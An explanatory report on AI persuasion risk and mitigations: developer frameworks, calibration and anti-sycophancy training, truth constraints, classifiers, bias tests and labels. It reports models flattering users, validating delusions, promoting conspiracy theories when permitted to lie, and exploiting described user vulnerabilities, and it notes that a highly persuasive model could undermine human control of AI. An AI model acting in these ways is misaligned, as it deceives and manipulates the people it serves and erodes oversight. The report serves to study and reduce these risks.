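Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, deals more directly with an authoritative or attractive manner than the safety frameworks do. It tells Claude not to flatter people, encourage engagement or reliance for its own sake, or influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. As a rough test, if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

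The constitution is also meant to protect users' independent judgement. Claude may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection, such as when someone wants working code but doesn't want to learn programming. On contested political questions, it should give balanced information and generally not share its opinions, but it should avoid false balance where the evidence is clear.

The constitution's honesty rules fit the expert answer well. Claude should volunteer relevant information by default, and it must not deliberately create a false impression through selective framing, even if every statement is true. The second rule may not cover a tilt that comes from training, because that tilt may not be deliberate. The duty to volunteer information would still cover the missing fee, although the constitution lets a business that deploys Claude limit what Claude volunteers for a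 legitimate reason.

Like the Model Spec, the constitution describes an aim. Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, include scores for sycophancy, encouraging users' delusions and political even-handedness. These tests measure Claude's responses but not their effect on what people believe.

xAI has a test for manipulation, but a narrow one. For xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company used OpenAI's MakeMeSay word game. Grok 4.20 won 8% of games, compared with 13% for Grok 4, and xAI concluded that the model posed no significant risk from advanced persuasion. That inference is weak. Steering a small model towards a word is very different from giving a person two dozen facts about immigration, and a version of Grok was among the models that on average out-persuaded champion debaters.

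Other developers publish less. Meta's 2025 safety framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not persuasion. DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose open models are widely used, are not known to have published a threshold for manipulation or a trial of how much their models change people's minds. The lack of published information matters more for open models because anyone can run them privately, and the developer cannot monitor those conversations.

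### Does persuasion belong among severe risks?

Critics immediately objected to OpenAI's decision. According to Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe saw it as a shift in the company's approach, while others praised the new framework for its clearer categories. The decision matters because a severe-risk framework can stop a release, whereas a product policy usually leads to corrections after release.

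The table sets out the disagreement under OpenAI's five criteria. Its arguments are inferences from the evidence on persuasion, because OpenAI has not published its own assessment of each criterion.

| To be tracked, a risk must be | Why persuasion might qualify | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A state could use a model to manipulate officials or large numbers of voters | The harm depends on what many separate people decide to do |
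| Measurable | Trials already measure changes in belief and behaviour | Effects in the lab can be ten times those in daily use |
| Severe | Mass refusal of a vaccine could kill thousands | No known case comes close |
| New since 2021 | Models now beat expert persuaders, at very little cost per conversation | Propaganda and fraud are much older than chatbots |
| Immediate or impossible to remedy | Nobody can easily rerun an election or recover money lost to fraud | Most changes of opinion fade within months |

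Google and OpenAI disagree less about manipulation than their frameworks suggest. Google sets a threshold for manipulation but recommends only moderate security for a model that reaches it, because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI makes a similar argument for solutions at the level of society, but concludes that the risk doesn't need a threshold.

The field evidence favours OpenAI's position, at least for politics today. Velez and colleagues conclude from their eight-week trial that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. Tadepalli treats persuasion as a rare hard-to-measure skill for which researchers can compare an AI's test scores with its real-world record, and finds that the record has not matched the scores. If that is right, a threshold based on lab results could delay useful models for little benefit.

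Safety frameworks are supposed to cover future models as well as current ones. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepts that society has to respond to much of the problem, but denies that this excuses OpenAI. The highest persuasion threshold in the first version of OpenAI's framework described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Such a model would be a severe risk by any definition, and it could undermine human control of AI by persuading people to act on its behalf. OpenAI's research on long-range autonomy still includes a model's ability to trick people when a task requires it, but the company does not commit to measuring persuasion itself before each release.

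OpenAI could make persuasion a "research category", a label it uses for capabilities that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet all five criteria. It moved nuclear weapons there when it stopped tracking them, but it didn't move persuasion. When thezvi asked OpenAI's model o3 about this, it recommended at least this status for persuasion. A model's opinion isn't much of an argument, but the suggestion is sensible, because a trial with 600 people costs very little compared with training a frontier model, and without regular trials a company would not know if persuasiveness had risen sharply. Everyday flattery and omissions will probably never cause severe harm in OpenAI's sense, so they belong in product policy however OpenAI classifies persuasion.

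### Training for calibrated confidence

Developers can reward a model for stating the right level of confidence. One method uses the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on a certain kind of question:

| Stated confidence | Penalty when right | Penalty when wrong | Average penalty |
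|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) added a penalty for inaccurate confidence to the usual reward for correct answers, and this improved calibration without a loss of accuracy. With the penalty, a model that has a 70% chance of being right scores best by stating 70%, so exaggerating its confidence lowers its expected score.

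Commercial models have improved too. xAI asks its models for a confidence score with each answer to a set of very hard questions, sorts the answers into ten bands by confidence, and compares confidence with accuracy in each band. The overall error fell from 58 percentage points for Grok 4 to 19 for Grok 4.20, or 26 when several copies of Grok 4.20 work together. A model that gave 90% confidence but was right a third of the time would have an error of about 58 points.

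Testers asked for these numbers, but users mostly read prose, so the benefit depends on whether the model also writes "I'm not sure" when its confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers do respond to such wording. That also creates the main drawback, because a patient may ignore good advice when the chatbot honestly says it is 70% sure.

### Training against sycophancy

To reduce sycophancy, xAI has a second model judge how severe the bad behaviour in an answer is, and lowers the reward for answers that show it. It applies this penalty either in exercises designed to provoke the behaviour or across many kinds of training task. xAI reports two tests of the result. In one, the user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer. In the other, two users with opposite beliefs, for example about whether aliens are real, ask the same question, and a judge checks whether the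 replies differ substantially.

| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.20, several copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes its answer after a wrong suggestion | 7% | 4% | 3% |
| Replies differ with the user's beliefs | 36% | 35% | 38% |

The model became less likely to give in on facts, but its replies still varied with the user's beliefs about as much as before. The second test, which measures this variation, is close to the comparison of eager and reluctant savers that would reveal a tilt towards agreement. Some variation is harmless, since a good reply to someone who believes in aliens may address different points from a reply to a sceptic. But a company that published only the first test's results would make its model look better than it is. In a separate audit, Grok 4.20 validated users' persistent delusions in 2% of cases, down from 8% for Grok 4.1, and xAI links this drop to its training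 against sycophancy.

OpenAI has also made progress since the GPT-4o withdrawal. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to elicit them. Within days, many users complained that the new model was cold, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers and made GPT-5 warmer. A developer that reduces flattery may lose users to one that doesn't, which is a reason for companies to publish comparable scores.

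### Holding a model to the truth

A simple instruction to be truthful can protect people from some kinds of persuasion by a model. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. When the researchers' instructions allowed the model to lie, it could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Compared with people who heard the case against the theory, those who heard the case for it rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and trusted AI more afterwards.

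Telling the model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies. One model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote them. A later correction also reversed the effect on people who had been misled.

The instruction works because a conspiracy theory has few true facts to support it. It would do much less about the expert answer, since the fund really has averaged 9% a year. The developer also has to supply it, because a propagandist who writes the model's standing instructions will leave it out. Models that follow instructions more faithfully may be easier to misuse in this way. In xAI's audit, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 32% of cases when its standing instructions encouraged misuse, twice the rate for Grok 4. xAI attributes the rise to better instruction-following.

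Refusing to write persuasive text also blocks legitimate uses. A novelist may need a convincing speech for a cult leader, and a teacher may want students to critique a conspiracy theorist's strongest argument.

### Classifiers for manipulative text

A classifier is a second model that reads each reply and flags or blocks manipulation. It can catch techniques that training has failed to remove, and a developer can update it without retraining the main model. But manipulation is uncommon and hard to define, which makes it difficult to flag accurately. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are manipulative, and a classifier catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 18 replies correctly and 49 wrongly, so nearly three-quarters of its flags would be false.

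Those hypothetical error rates are optimistic. On difficult examples, the AI judge that Akbulut and colleagues used matched human raters only 57% of the time. A classifier this inaccurate is suitable for estimating how often a model manipulates people or for choosing conversations for a person to review, but not for blocking replies automatically. It might, for example, block a chatbot from telling a smoker about the risk of lung cancer, which is an appeal to fear that few people would want filtered out.

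### Tests of political even-handedness

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political slant in late 2025. Anthropic's test gives a model pairs of requests from opposing political sides, such as one for the Democratic case on healthcare and one for the Republican case. A grading model then checks whether the model answered both equally thoroughly and willingly. Across 1,350 pairs, the scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Another copy of Claude did the grading, but Anthropic got broadly similar results with GPT-5 as the grader.

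OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics to test its models for political bias. The questions on each topic ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative in their wording. OpenAI checked the replies for faults such as expressing personal opinions, covering one side more fully and inflaming the user's feelings. GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than earlier models, and bias was most common when the question was emotionally charged. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies, or fewer than 100,000 in every billion, showed signs of political bias.

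Both tests are easy to repeat, and developers could adapt them to other subjects, for example by asking for the case for and against a fund. Their weakness is that a model can treat two opposing requests evenly while telling each user only what they want to hear. A chatbot that wrote equally glowing essays for a Democrat and a Republican would do well on Anthropic's main score, so the company separately measures how often replies acknowledge opposing views. Training models for high scores could also produce false balance on questions where the evidence favours one side.

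### Labels and prompts to check

Labels that identify AI content are the easiest measure to adopt, but they do not seem to reduce persuasion. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) tested AI-written policy arguments on 1,601 Americans. Some participants were told that an AI had written the message, some were told that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinions by nearly ten points on average. More than nine in ten of those shown a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved.

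That trial used single messages about policy. Ibrahim's experiment with warning labels found a similar result in live conversations with a flattering chatbot, so the finding holds for both authoritative and attractive persuasiveness. This would make sense if people are responding to the argument or the approval, since learning the source changes neither. A company therefore can't rely on labels to offset a one-sided answer.

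*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that interrupt people's reliance on an AI adviser, for example by asking them to decide for themselves first or making them wait for the advice. These designs reduced blind acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked the most effective ones least, and the benefit went mainly to those who already enjoyed hard thinking. The adviser gave short suggestions about the nutrition of meals, so it is uncertain whether the designs would work in a long, friendly conversation.

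A chatbot could use a milder version only for high-stakes decisions. Before recommending a fund, it could ask the saver when they will need the money and what fee they would accept, then link to the page of the annual report that lists the fee. That would take the saver a minute and point them to the fact that matters, instead of just telling them to verify the answer. Nobody appears to have tested this in a trial.

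### Limits on data and on length

Developers could also remove material about psychological weaknesses from a model's training data, to try to keep it from learning how to exploit people. The best evidence that filtering can work comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text relevant to biological weapons before training. The resulting models had little knowledge of the subject, resisted long attempts to teach it to them afterwards, and performed normally on other tasks. They could still use dangerous information included in a prompt.

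Persuasion would be much harder to filter out of training data than instructions for making a pathogen. Those instructions appear in fairly few technical documents, while people flatter, frighten and shame each other in novels, advertisements and ordinary conversation. A model with no information about human weaknesses would also be a poor tutor or counsellor, and couldn't warn someone that a caller was using a scammer's tricks.

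Limiting a model's access to information about the user is more practical. In the PersuSafety tests, models used more unethical tactics when given a description of the user's vulnerabilities. A company could stop its chatbot from using remembered details such as loneliness or debt when it recommends a product. This would sometimes make the advice worse, because a saver's debts are relevant to whether they should buy a fund at all. A better rule might allow the chatbot to use such details to advise caution but not to win agreement, although developers would have difficulty checking how a model was using them.

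Length is easier to control. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that coached debaters tied with a model held to human speed and length, so a cap on length would probably remove much of a model's advantage in an argument. But a cap would make the model less useful to people who want a full answer, and a chatbot limited to three sentences about an investment fund might describe only its returns and leave out its risks.
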